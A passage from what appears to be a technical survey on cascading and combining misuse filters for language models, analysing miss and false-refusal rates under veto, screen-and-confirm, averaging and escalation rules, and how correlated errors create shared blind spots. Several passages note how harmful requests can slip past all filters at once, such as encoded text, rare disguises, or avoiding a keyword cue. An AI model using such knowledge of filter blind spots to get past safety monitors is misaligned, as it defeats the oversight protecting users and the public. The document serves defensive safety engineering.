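*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still advises against a cascade when the first model's accuracy is below 60%, because a model close to guessing would have to pass 90% to 100% of cases to the next stage. Operators of misuse filters can't use this figure directly, because when harm is rare, a filter can miss most harmful cases and still have high overall accuracy. They need to measure accuracy on harmful and harmless cases separately.

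### Veto and screen-and-confirm

Veto and screen-and-confirm can both be treated as first-answer cascades in which the early filter has fewer options. It can only block a case or pass it on under the veto rule, and can only clear a case or pass it on under screen-and-confirm.

Screen-and-confirm resembles the face detection systems that made cascades popular. According to Wang and colleagues, Viola and Jones introduced the term "cascade". The early stages can only reject regions of an image, and only the final stage can declare a face. Most regions contain no face, so rejecting them early, with little computation, saves most of the work. Most traffic screened for misuse is similarly harmless.

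Having a second model check what the first one flags can greatly reduce false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language models used for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), works through an example with assumed rates. Only 5% of the suspected vulnerabilities are real. The first model flags 90% of the real ones and 30% of the others, and the second confirms 85% of the real ones and 10% of the others. A model's likelihood ratio is the share of real vulnerabilities it flags divided by the share of false ones it flags, which is 3 for the first model and 8.5 for the second. If the models err independently, the ratios multiply to 25.5, and precision rises from 0.14 with the first model alone to 0.57 with both.

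But the second model also rejects real findings. Out of 10,000 suspected vulnerabilities, 500 are real. The first model flags 3,300, of which 450 are real. The second model keeps about 668 of those, of which about 383 are real, so the share of real vulnerabilities caught falls from 90% to 76.5%. *Agentic Security* also warns that two prompts to the same model are not a true cascade, because the second check adds nothing if it repeats the first one's errors.

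Under screen-and-confirm, a harmful case gets through if either filter fails to flag it, so the miss rate is at least that of the filter that misses more. The false refusal rate is at most that of the filter with fewer false refusals. Under the veto rule, a harmful case gets through only if both filters miss it, so the miss rate is at most that of the filter that misses less, but the false refusal rate is at least that of the filter with more false refusals. These limits hold even if the filters' errors are dependent.

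The next table applies all three rules to the filters from the worked example, again assuming independence. An abstention by filter 1 counts as a flag under screen-and-confirm but not under the veto rule. The last two columns assume that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful.

| System | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Share of traffic filter 2 reads | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
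| Filter 2 alone | 5.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 105 |
| First-answer | 3.4% | 0.2% | 9.9% | 21 |
| Veto | 1.5% | 1.1% | 99.9% | 112 |
| Screen-and-confirm | 6.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 11 |

The veto rule misses the least harm, but it saves almost no computation because filter 2 must process nearly everything. Screen-and-confirm has the fewest false refusals but misses more harm than filter 2 alone. Only the first-answer rule improves on filter 2 in both missed harm and false refusals.

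The best rule depends on L, which in Chow's rule is how many times worse a miss is than a false refusal. In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, moving from screen-and-confirm to the first-answer rule prevents 3.5 misses and adds about 990 false refusals, which is worthwhile if L is above about 280. Moving from there to the veto rule prevents another 1.9 misses and adds about 9,000 false refusals, which is worthwhile only if L is above roughly 4,700. These values assume that the filters' thresholds stay fixed. An operator who uses the veto rule would normally raise both thresholds to reduce false refusals, which would undo some of the reduction in misses.

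### Averaging scores

With score averaging, each filter returns a number, and the system blocks a case if the average is above a threshold. The average always lies between the lowest and highest scores. So if each filter flags cases that score above the same threshold, averaging misses at least as many harmful cases as the veto rule, which blocks when any filter flags the case, and at most as many as a rule that blocks only when every filter does.

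When two filters disagree, the result of averaging their scores depends on how extreme each score is. The filter in the toy example gave the harmful request I a score of 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, averaging would block the request only if a second filter scored it above 0.91, whereas under the veto rule any score above 0.5 would be enough. A filter whose scores are close to 0 and 1, like the reasoning model that Chegini and colleagues tested, will therefore often outweigh one with less extreme scores, even when it is wrong. Calibrating each filter before averaging reduces this problem.

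The averaged system can also abstain as a whole, using a band around the threshold as a single filter does.

### Escalation on disagreement

Kolawole and colleagues use agreement within a group of models to decide which cases to pass on. Their method, agreement-based cascading, has several levels, each with a group of similarly sized models. If a large enough share of the group votes for the same answer, that answer is final. Otherwise the case goes to a level with larger models. The last level answers whether or not its models agree. When the models provide scores, the method can use the average score for the majority answer instead of the vote share.

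For misuse filters, the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the whole group clears, plus the share on which the group splits and the stronger filter clears the case:

miss rate = P(all clear) + P(group splits, stronger filter clears)

Suppose the group has two filters that each miss 5% of harmful cases and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and a third filter with the same error rates decides whenever they disagree. If all three err independently, the first two will both miss the same harmful case 0.25% of the time and disagree on 9.5% of harmful cases. The third filter clears 5% of those disagreements, for a total miss rate of about 0.73%. The false refusal rate, calculated the same way, is about 0.03%. A veto rule would block every case on which the first two disagree, giving a miss rate of 0.25% and a false refusal rate of 1.99%. Compared with the veto rule, escalation therefore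 produces a few more misses and far fewer false refusals, the same trade-off as adding a filter to a first-answer chain.

These are the best figures of any system so far, but they also depend most on the filters' errors being independent. If the filters all missed the same 2% of harmful cases, the miss rate would be at least 2%, and no disagreement between the filters would reveal the problem.

In tests on image and text classification, agreement-based cascading usually improved accuracy by one or two points. Between 52% and 93% of cases, depending on the task, stopped at the early levels, which use fewer resources. Groups of two or three models typically gave the best balance of accuracy and resource use. When Kolawole and colleagues paid for language models by the request, their method cost between a half and a twenty-fifth as much as other recent cascades. The saving isn't guaranteed,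 because a case on which the group disagrees must go through every model in the group and then the large model. If the models are all similar in size, most cases are hard, and the group runs one model at a time, the cascade can use more resources than running the large model on every case.

A group of models can also abstain without passing the case on. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained models that differed only in their random starting point or in a single training example. The models vote, and the ensemble abstains unless the leading answer beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models abstained on 1% to 5% of cases in most tests, and separately trained ensembles never contradicted each other on the cases they answered.

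A significance test is hard for a small group of filters to pass. At the 5% level, ten filters choosing between "block" and "clear" would have to vote at least nine to one. Five filters could never give an answer, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 6.25%. A service with two or three filters would have to use a plain vote share instead.

The guarantee in Black and colleagues is also about consistency. With a chosen probability, the ensemble either abstains or gives the answer that most models from the same training procedure would give, whether or not that answer is right.

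### When the last filter abstains

Adding stages increases coverage but often leaves some cases without a verdict. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested cascades in which weak language models pass the cases they abstain on to stronger ones. Three-model cascades answered 77% to 81% of cases, leaving about a fifth undecided, while the strongest single model answered 64% to 70%.

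People can decide doubtful cases, but the number they must review rises quickly with the required accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested a cascade that predicted a car's next movement and passed doubtful cases to a human, who they assumed was always right. The model alone was 84.5% accurate.

| Accuracy of model and human together | Cases passed to the human |
|---|---|
| 95.1% | 28.9% |
| 99.1% | 59.7% |
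| 99.9% | 80.7% |

A service with a million requests a day could not send even the smallest of these shares to reviewers. The percentages don't apply to misuse filters, because driving is a different task and the model dates from 2017. But the steep rise comes from errors the model makes with high confidence, and misuse filters also make such errors.

Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, ask whether a query that will get no answer has to go through every model first. In their terms, a model "defers" when it passes a query on, and the cascade "abstains" when it returns no answer. They give each early model two confidence thresholds. The model answers if its confidence is above the upper one, defers if it is between them, and makes the cascade abstain if it is below the lower one. This can work because small and large language models tend to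 struggle with the same queries, so very low confidence from the small model partly predicts that the large one will abstain too.

One study tested 16 pairs of models on six benchmarks, comparing early abstention with a cascade in which only the last model can abstain. On average, early abstention reduced cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but raised the abstention rate by 4.1 percentage points. A combined loss that weighs all three fell by 2.2% on average. It fell most, by 7.3%, on a summarisation benchmark, and rose by 2.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

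Errors fell only modestly considering how many more queries went unanswered. The average error rate dropped from 13.7% to 13.0%, with about six extra abstentions for each error avoided. Most of the benefit is reduced computation, and Zellinger and colleagues found it mainly where users care about cost and don't mind abstentions much.

Every case in a misuse cascade still needs a verdict, so the effect of stopping before the second filter depends on how the system handles undecided cases. If the system blocks them by default, stopping early can't add misses, but it blocks harmless requests that the second filter would have cleared. If the system clears them by default, the only errors that stopping early can add are misses. If people review them, the review queue grows.

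### Saving computation and reducing misses

Most of these designs were meant to save computation. Wang and colleagues required their cascade to match the accuracy of its largest model, then minimised the share of images that reached that model. Their best pair used 37% less computation than the larger model alone. Adding a third, faster model at the front of this pair increased the computation, because many images then passed through all three. Jitkrittum and colleagues also aim for comparable accuracy with less computation on average, and Kolawole and colleagues aim to replace an expensive model without losing accuracy. Early abstention counts errors as well as computation, but it doesn't treat a miss as worse than a false refusal. Black and colleagues instead wanted consistent answers, and their ensembles need more computation than a single model.

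None of these studies measured misses and false refusals separately on misuse data, so they don't show that a cascade misses less harm than its best filter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides some evidence on whether cascades improve accuracy in general. It tested cascades in which fast classifiers graded essays, chatbot replies and other text against written criteria, and passed uncertain grades to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, the best cascade with a low-priced language model beat the strongest single judge by only 2.7 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that these cascades mainly save money. As in the two-filter condition above, a cascade can improve on its second judge only in cases that the first judge keeps and gets right but the second would have gotten wrong, and there were few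 such cases.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) reports larger gains from cascades chosen from a pool of eight language models and tested on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the others. However, the best single model for a given budget is often not the most accurate in the pool, so an operator who could afford to run the most accurate filter on every request might gain much less from a cascade, or nothing.

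## What dependent errors do to the combined error rate

Most of the combined error rates above assume that filters err independently. If the filters tend to err on the same requests, the true rate can be many times higher or somewhat lower, depending on the rule that combines their decisions.

### Two filters that miss the same cases

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of two filters joined by the veto rule, and let phi (φ) be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same cases. The share of harmful cases that both filters miss, which is the system's miss rate, is

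joint miss = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. If a filter scores 1 for each harmful case it misses and 0 for each it catches, the average product of two filters' scores is their joint miss rate. Subtracting m₁m₂, the joint miss rate under independence, gives the covariance of the scores. Phi is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)). The formula is therefore exact for any pair of filters that each miss some harmful cases and catch others.

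If two filters each miss 5% and the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%. This is more than ten times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

Even a weak correlation can raise the joint miss rate several-fold when the filters are good. At φ = 0.1, two filters that each miss 5% have a joint miss rate of 0.725%, almost three times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Two filters that each miss 1% have a joint miss rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the independent rate of 0.01%.

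An operator has to measure this correlation on harmful cases alone. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so a correlation calculated over all traffic would mostly reflect shared false refusals.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

An operator who knows the two miss rates but not φ can still bound the joint miss rate. The upper bound, as before, is the smaller of m₁ and m₂. The lower bound is m₁ + m₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, because two sets of misses must overlap if their rates add up to more than 100%.

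The lower limit is zero for any two reasonably good filters, but some real filters miss enough to raise it above zero. Faulkner and colleagues found miss rates of 59% for Granite Guardian and 49% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A veto system made of the two would miss between 8% and 49%, or about 29% if their errors were independent.

The limits also restrict φ. If one filter misses 1% of harmful cases and another misses 5%, φ reaches its maximum of about 0.44 when the second filter misses every case that the first one does. A moderate correlation can therefore mean that the second filter adds nothing under the veto rule. At the lower limit, two filters that each miss 5% of harmful cases and never miss the same case have a φ of only −0.053.

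### The effect reverses with the rule

Under screen-and-confirm, a misuse case gets through if either filter misses it, so the miss rate is m₁ + m₂ minus the joint miss rate. Overlap between the misses lowers this rate, because a case that both filters miss counts only once. The reverse holds for false refusals, where overlap lowers the combined rate under the veto rule and raises it under screen-and-confirm.

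The table assumes that each filter misses 5% of harmful cases and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It uses the same φ for both kinds of error, although real filters could have a different value for each.

| φ | Veto: misses | Screen-and-confirm: misses | Veto: false refusals | Screen-and-confirm: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
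| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

At φ = 1 the two filters make identical errors, so either system does exactly what one filter would do alone.

An operator using the veto rule therefore wants filters that miss different harmful cases but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. That may be hard, because building two filters differently will probably make both kinds of error more independent. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, moving from φ = 0.5 to φ = 0 for both kinds of error would prevent about 2.4 misses and add about 4,950 false refusals. With the thresholds fixed, that is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2,100 times as bad as a false refusal.

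Escalation on disagreement is also vulnerable to correlated misses. If φ is 0.5 between the first two filters in the earlier example, they both miss the same 2.6% of harmful cases, and those cases never reach the third filter. If the filters' errors were independent, the whole system would miss about 0.73%.

### The first-answer cascade with dependent errors

In the worked example of a first-answer cascade, filter 2 missed 5% of harmful cases whatever filter 1 did. But a case that filter 1 abstains on is probably also harder than average for filter 2.

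| What filter 1 does | Share of harmful cases | Filter 2 misses if independent | Filter 2 misses if dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Abstains | 28% | 5% | 15% |
| Clears | 2% | 5% | 40% |

Filter 2 still misses 5% overall in the dependent version, since 0.28 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.05. The cascade, however, now misses

0.02 + 0.28 × 0.15 = 0.062, or 6.2%

With dependent errors, the cascade misses more than the 5% of harmful cases that filter 2 would miss alone. With independent errors, it missed fewer than filter 2, only 3.4%, because filter 1 blocked 3.5% of harmful cases that filter 2 would have cleared. When the errors are dependent, filter 1 blocks no such cases, and it still clears 1.2% that filter 2 would have blocked.

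An operator who tested each filter separately on a random sample of harmful cases would get the same results in both versions. To tell the versions apart, the operator has to test filter 2 on the cases that filter 1 passes on, of which filter 2 misses 15% in one version and 5% in the other.

Phi, the correlation between the two filters' misses, is a poor guide to the cascade's miss rate here. In the dependent example, phi is about 0.23, counting an abstention as no miss, and the cascade misses 6.2% of harmful cases. If filter 2 instead missed all of the 2% of harmful cases that filter 1 clears, and its remaining misses (3% of harmful cases) all fell where filter 1 abstains, phi would rise to about 0.62, but the cascade's miss rate would drop to 5%. Shared misses don't add to the cascade's miss rate because the cascade already misses every harmful case that filter 1 clears.

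With the same individual rates, the cascade's miss rate can range from 2%, if filter 2 catches every case on which filter 1 abstains, to 7%, if all of filter 2's misses are among those cases. Kolawole and colleagues proved the upper limit for any dependence. The false refusal rate can range from 0.1% to 1.1%, compared with 1% for filter 2 alone. A cascade with lower rates of both kinds of error than its second filter when errors are independent can therefore have higher rates of both when they are dependent.

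### Why separately built filters err together

Filters can fail on the same inputs even if their developers share no code, data or ideas. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having several teams write versions of the same program and using a majority vote to override any single faulty version. This approach depended on the versions failing on different inputs.

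Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained why they might not. Their model gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

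The variance can't be negative, so two versions from the same process will fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. They fail together exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

The same argument applies to filters. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, with a 1% chance that any given filter misses them, and the other 10% are hard, with a 41% chance. The average miss rate is 5%, and the variance of difficulty is 0.0144. Two filters therefore both miss a request with probability 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169, or 1.69%, which is almost seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. The phi correlation between their errors is about 0.30, even though the teams had no contact. Encoded requests are one plausible hard group, since every filter in *TRACE* handled them poorly. Training filters on the same data can add shared errors.

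In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. On 1,255 inputs, however, two or more programs failed together, roughly ten times as many inputs as would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

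Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. They compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, and at limited precision the two comparisons can give different answers. The experiment covers only one program and one group of programmers, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to filters, but it does show that errors can't be assumed independent just because programs were developed separately.

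Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

joint failure = (mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Covariance can also be negative. If the requests that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, two filters can miss fewer requests together than independent filters would. If each method in the previous example had a different hard 10%, both filters would still miss 5%, but the joint miss rate would fall to 0.09%, compared with 0.25% under independence and 1.69% when the hard cases are the same. The gain comes entirely from having different hard cases, so two methods that seem very different but struggle with the same requests would not produce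 it.

Classifiers with different inputs come closer to this ideal than classifiers that read the same input. *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences* (Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) measured correlations between classifiers' abstentions, or "I don't know" (IDK) outputs. Four versions of the ResNet image classifier with different numbers of layers had pairwise correlations between 0.58 and 0.69. Four vehicle detectors using sound, ground vibration and video had correlations between −0.07 and 0.27, and the highest was between two detectors that both used the vibration data. These correlations don't show how often the classifiers were confidently wrong together. Misuse filters that all read the same text are more like the ResNets than the vehicle detectors.

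### More than two filters

The correlation between each pair of filters is not enough to predict the combined error rate of three or more. Two simple models can have the same correlation for every pair and still give different error rates for the whole group.

One model has a shared blind spot, a share b of harmful cases that every filter misses. The filters err independently on everything else, with a miss rate r. Under the veto rule, N filters miss

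b + (1 − b)rᴺ

Adding filters shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change b. If each filter misses 5% and b is 2%, two filters together miss 2.09%, three miss about 2.003%, and no number of filters can bring the combined miss rate below 2%.

The other model has a common latent factor, an unobserved quantity that makes a case easier or harder for all filters at once. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a version of it called a Gaussian copula to describe errors by language models. Each model j has a hidden score on each case:

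Zⱼ = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ

Here U is the common factor, ξⱼ is noise specific to model j, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Model j errs when its score falls below a threshold set to match its error rate. ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is different from φ. For two filters that each miss 5%, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.24.

The next table compares the two models under the veto rule. Each filter misses 5% of harmful cases, and ρ is 0.55. The blind spot is set to 1.23% of harmful cases so that any two filters have the same joint miss rate in both models.

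| Filters | Independent errors | Common latent factor | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.38% | 1.38% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.62% | 1.24% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.23% | 1.23% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.06% | 1.23% |

With a common latent factor, each new filter has some chance of catching even a hard case, so the miss rate keeps falling, whereas a third filter barely helps if there is a blind spot. An operator who has tested the filters only in pairs can't tell which model applies. Testing three filters on the same 1,000 harmful cases would show about 6 joint misses under the latent-factor model and about 12 under the blind-spot model, though chance could partly hide the difference.

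The miss rate in the latent-factor column falls with more filters, but every filter in a veto system also adds false refusals. Ten filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless cases would together block 9.6% if those errors were independent.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that a floor exists once the combining rule has to control both kinds of error. In their setting, half the cases have each label, and all models have the same error rate ε and the same ρ for every pair. With infinitely many models, the best possible rule still errs with probability

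Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that with so many models, the private noise averages out and only U remains. When U is low enough, most of the models are wrong, and a rule that sees only their answers can't distinguish this from a case with the opposite label on which most are right. For an error rate of 5% and ρ = 0.55, the floor is about 1.3%. Misuse filtering breaks the assumptions of equal error rates and balanced labels, so this figure is only an illustration.

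Turkmen and colleagues tested the copula model on 12 language models answering medical exam questions in a true-or-false format. They fitted ρ separately to each pair of language models, averaging 0.55, and used the fitted copula to predict how many would be wrong on the same question. The prediction closely matched the data, which supports the copula model for groups of more than two, although a blind spot of about 1% could be hard to see in such a comparison.

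Combining these language models brought little improvement. The best group of five, chosen for how much information its members' answers gave together, was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with about 17% for GPT-5-chat alone. A method that penalised similar answers too heavily did worse, at around 17.3%, because it picked weak models for the sake of variety. If errors were independent, the best group of any size would be the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a somewhat weaker filter can be the better addition, but only if it catches enough of what the others miss to make up for its own errors.

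### Results for IDK cascades

Researchers in real-time computing have proved results about how dependence affects a first-answer cascade of IDK classifiers. They mostly want to minimise the average time until a classifier answers, and they count any sufficiently confident answer as a success. Their results therefore describe how abstentions overlap, and apply more directly to a misuse cascade's workload than to its misses.

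*Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines* (Baruah, Burns and colleagues, 2022) solves the problem for independent classifiers and for fully dependent ones. If the classifiers are independent, the fastest cascade runs them in order of running time divided by the probability of answering, starting with the lowest ratio. The proof shows that swapping two neighbouring classifiers saves time whenever their ratios are out of order. The last classifier always answers, so the cascade should leave out any classifier with a higher ratio than the last one's. In one example, adding a classifier that takes 3 time units and answers only 20% of cases raises a cascade's average time from 9 units to 9.4.

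Two classifiers are fully dependent if the weaker one answers only cases that the stronger one would also answer. Running the weaker one second is then useless. If it runs first and abstains, the stronger one's chance of answering falls from P₂ to

(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − P₁)

where P₁ is the weaker one's chance of answering. With P₁ = 0.6 and P₂ = 0.8, the stronger classifier answers only half of the cases it receives.

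Baruah and colleagues also consider several groups of classifiers, with full dependence inside each group and independence between groups. The probability that every classifier abstains is then the product of each group's lowest abstention rate. If one group contains classifiers that answer 50% and 80% of cases, and another contains one that answers 75%, all three abstain on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases. Removing the 50% classifier would not change this figure, although keeping it might save time by handling easy cases quickly.

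Real classifiers usually fall between these extremes. Abdelzaher and colleagues handle arbitrary dependence by running all n classifiers on the same test cases and recording how often each of the 2ⁿ combinations of answers and abstentions occurs. The chance that a stage runs depends on which classifiers came before it but not on their order. An algorithm can therefore find the fastest cascade without trying every ordering, which is practical for up to about 20 classifiers. A misuse filter that can block, clear or abstain has three outcomes, so four filters would have 81 combinations for harmful cases and 81 for harmless ones. Many of the combinations for harmful cases would contain few test cases or none.

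The measured results show how badly an assumption of independence can fail:

| Measure | If independent | If fully dependent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four ResNet classifiers abstain | 5.4% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| All four vehicle detectors abstain | 1.3% | 9.3% | 3.1% |

The largest ResNet answered 59% of all images, but only 34% of those on which the smallest had abstained. With full dependence, the second figure would have been 28%. An engineer who assumed independence would have predicted an average running time of 111 milliseconds for a cascade of all four classifiers plus a final one that always answers, but the true average was 405 milliseconds. Even for the vehicle detectors, whose abstentions were nearly uncorrelated, the prediction was 110 milliseconds and the true average was 242.5.

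If people were the last stage of a misuse cascade, the same mistake would send them more cases than planned. A service that planned for people to review 5.4% of cases but had to send them 31.8% would need almost six times as many reviewers. Baruah, Burns and Davis note in *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades* that a cascade's speed depends heavily on predictions of how its classifiers will behave, and that accurate predictions are hard to obtain.

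*Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty* (Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, 2023) considers a vehicle that must detect hazards ahead. It uses the veto rule, which treats the path as unsafe if any classifier reports a hazard. The algorithm minimises the false positive rate instead of time, choosing among sets of classifiers that keep the miss rate under a fixed limit and finish by the deadline. It works under any dependence between the classifiers' errors because it uses the measured joint error rates of every possible set.

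An operator of misuse filters could use the same method with enough labelled harmful cases. Once a set of filters meets the limit on misses, the operator has no reason to add another, because under the veto rule an extra filter can't reduce false refusals. However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the test data, and new jailbreaks could change the joint miss rate without affecting the operator's existing measurements.

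To catch confident wrong answers that a first-answer cascade would accept, Baruah, Bate and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Synthesis of Fault-Tolerant IDK Cascades for Real-Time Classification*, require a second classifier to agree before the cascade accepts an answer. If the two disagree, or too few classifiers answer, a final classifier decides, which the method assumes is always right. Each classifier has an "exclusivity set" of others that can't confirm its answers because they are likely to fail in the same way, either from using the same sensor or from having results that are too strongly correlated.

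This protection makes the cascade much slower. With nine vehicle detectors and a final classifier that takes 40 seconds, the fastest cascade averages 0.48 seconds without confirmation and 23.9 seconds with it. Most of the detectors share a sensor with others, so the cascade often runs out of eligible pairs and has to use the final classifier.

Baruah and colleagues treat correlations of up to 0.1 as a sign of independence, but that threshold is too high for rare errors. By the formula for φ, if two classifiers are each wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 makes their joint error rate almost three times what it would be under independence. Several of Baruah and colleagues' correlations are almost identical to the abstention correlations that Abdelzaher and colleagues had reported for the same detectors, so they seem to measure whether two classifiers abstain together. Two classifiers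 could abstain on different requests and still both confidently clear the same harmful request.

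## Why filters trained on the same data fail together

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, hard inputs alone are enough to make separately built filters fail together. Filters often also have training sources in common, such as public datasets, an open model that their developers fine-tuned, or a large model that labelled their data. Filters that share one of these sources tend to miss the same harmful requests, and each source leads to a different set of misses.

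### What two filters can share

Filters trained on the same labelled examples have the same gaps. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses a rare group that makes up a share p of the population. A random sample of n examples contains no member of the group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that happens, nothing in the data distinguishes the group, so every model trained on the sample can fail on it and still have high overall accuracy.

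Suppose one request in 100,000 uses a particular disguise, and developers collect a random sample of 100,000 requests. The chance that the sample contains no example of the disguise is about 37%. With 300,000 requests it is about 5%, and with 500,000 about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method avoids this need for data. To reduce the chance of a joint failure to γ, the sample size must grow in proportion to log(1/γ). A larger sample still doesn't help against a jailbreak that attackers invent after the collection ends, because no request used it at the time.

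A strong cue in the data can have a similar effect. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that two models make nearly the same predictions when the features they share predict the outcome very well. For instance, if examples that name a nerve agent are almost always harmful, every filter may rely on the name, and a harmful request that avoids it could get past them all.

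Some developers have a language model write the training examples, following a written policy. Anthropic does this for its Constitutional Classifiers and calls the policy a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) used one about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filters trained on examples from the same pipeline will all tend to miss harms that the policy's writers didn't think of and phrasings that the language model rarely produces. Generating more examples from the same policy won't fix the gaps in the policy.

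Filters can also share a teacher, a model whose outputs serve as training labels. They then tend to copy its mistakes, and testing won't reveal those mistakes if the same teacher also labels the test set. Taking a majority vote of several language models, as Wu and colleagues did for *TRACE*, helps only if the models make different mistakes. The labels can also be probabilities, which convey the teacher's uncertainty. When Cunningham and colleagues trained a filter on probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, it performed about as well as when they used the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data.

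Filters fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same ability to understand text. If the base model handles a language or an encoding badly, a little fine-tuning on ordinary English requests probably won't fix that in any of them. But a shared base model doesn't always make errors coincide. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested this with CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a language model, and found mixed results. Failures overlapped more with linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on a fixed base model's outputs, than with fine-tuning, which also changes the base model.

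A filter can also use activations from the protected model, the one that answers the user. Activations are numbers the model computes while processing a request, and a probe is a small classifier trained on them. Two probes on the same model receive only its activations as input, so if a harmful request produces much the same activations as a harmless one, both probes will miss it. The model's own refusal training may well fail on that request too, so the system could lose several layers of protection at once.

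### How much averaging can help

Suppose a system averages the scores of K filters. Over harmful cases, each filter's scores have variance s², and each pair of filters has correlation r. Adding up the K variances and the K(K − 1) covariances of rs², then dividing by K², gives

variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/K)

Adding filters shrinks only the second term, (1 − r)/K. With a correlation of r = 0.6 and K = 5 filters, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 times a single filter's variance, and adding more filters can't bring it below 0.6. Five uncorrelated filters would reduce it to 0.2.

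If the scores also follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how many harmful cases the average score misses. In the next table, each filter misses 5% of harmful cases on its own, and the threshold stays fixed.

| Filters averaged | Variance at r = 0.6 | Misses at r = 0.6 | Misses at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 2.3% | 0.01% |
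| 10 | 0.64 | 2.0% | practically 0 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 1.7% | 0 |

The limit of 1.7% equals the floor that Turkmen and colleagues derived for combining yes-or-no answers when ρ is 0.6. The errors are less correlated than the scores, with a phi of about 0.27.

### Correlated errors in general language models

Most of the measurements below come from general language models doing tasks other than misuse filtering. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the coffee drunk at a conference. They measured each error in powers of ten. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models.

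By the variance formula, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to only 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models to 1.65. In practice, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers, but the mixture was no better than its best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than averaging answers from the most accurate model alone.

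When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. If misuse filters behaved the same way, letting them revise their answers like this would remove the disagreements a system uses to decide which cases to escalate, but leave the shared misses in place.

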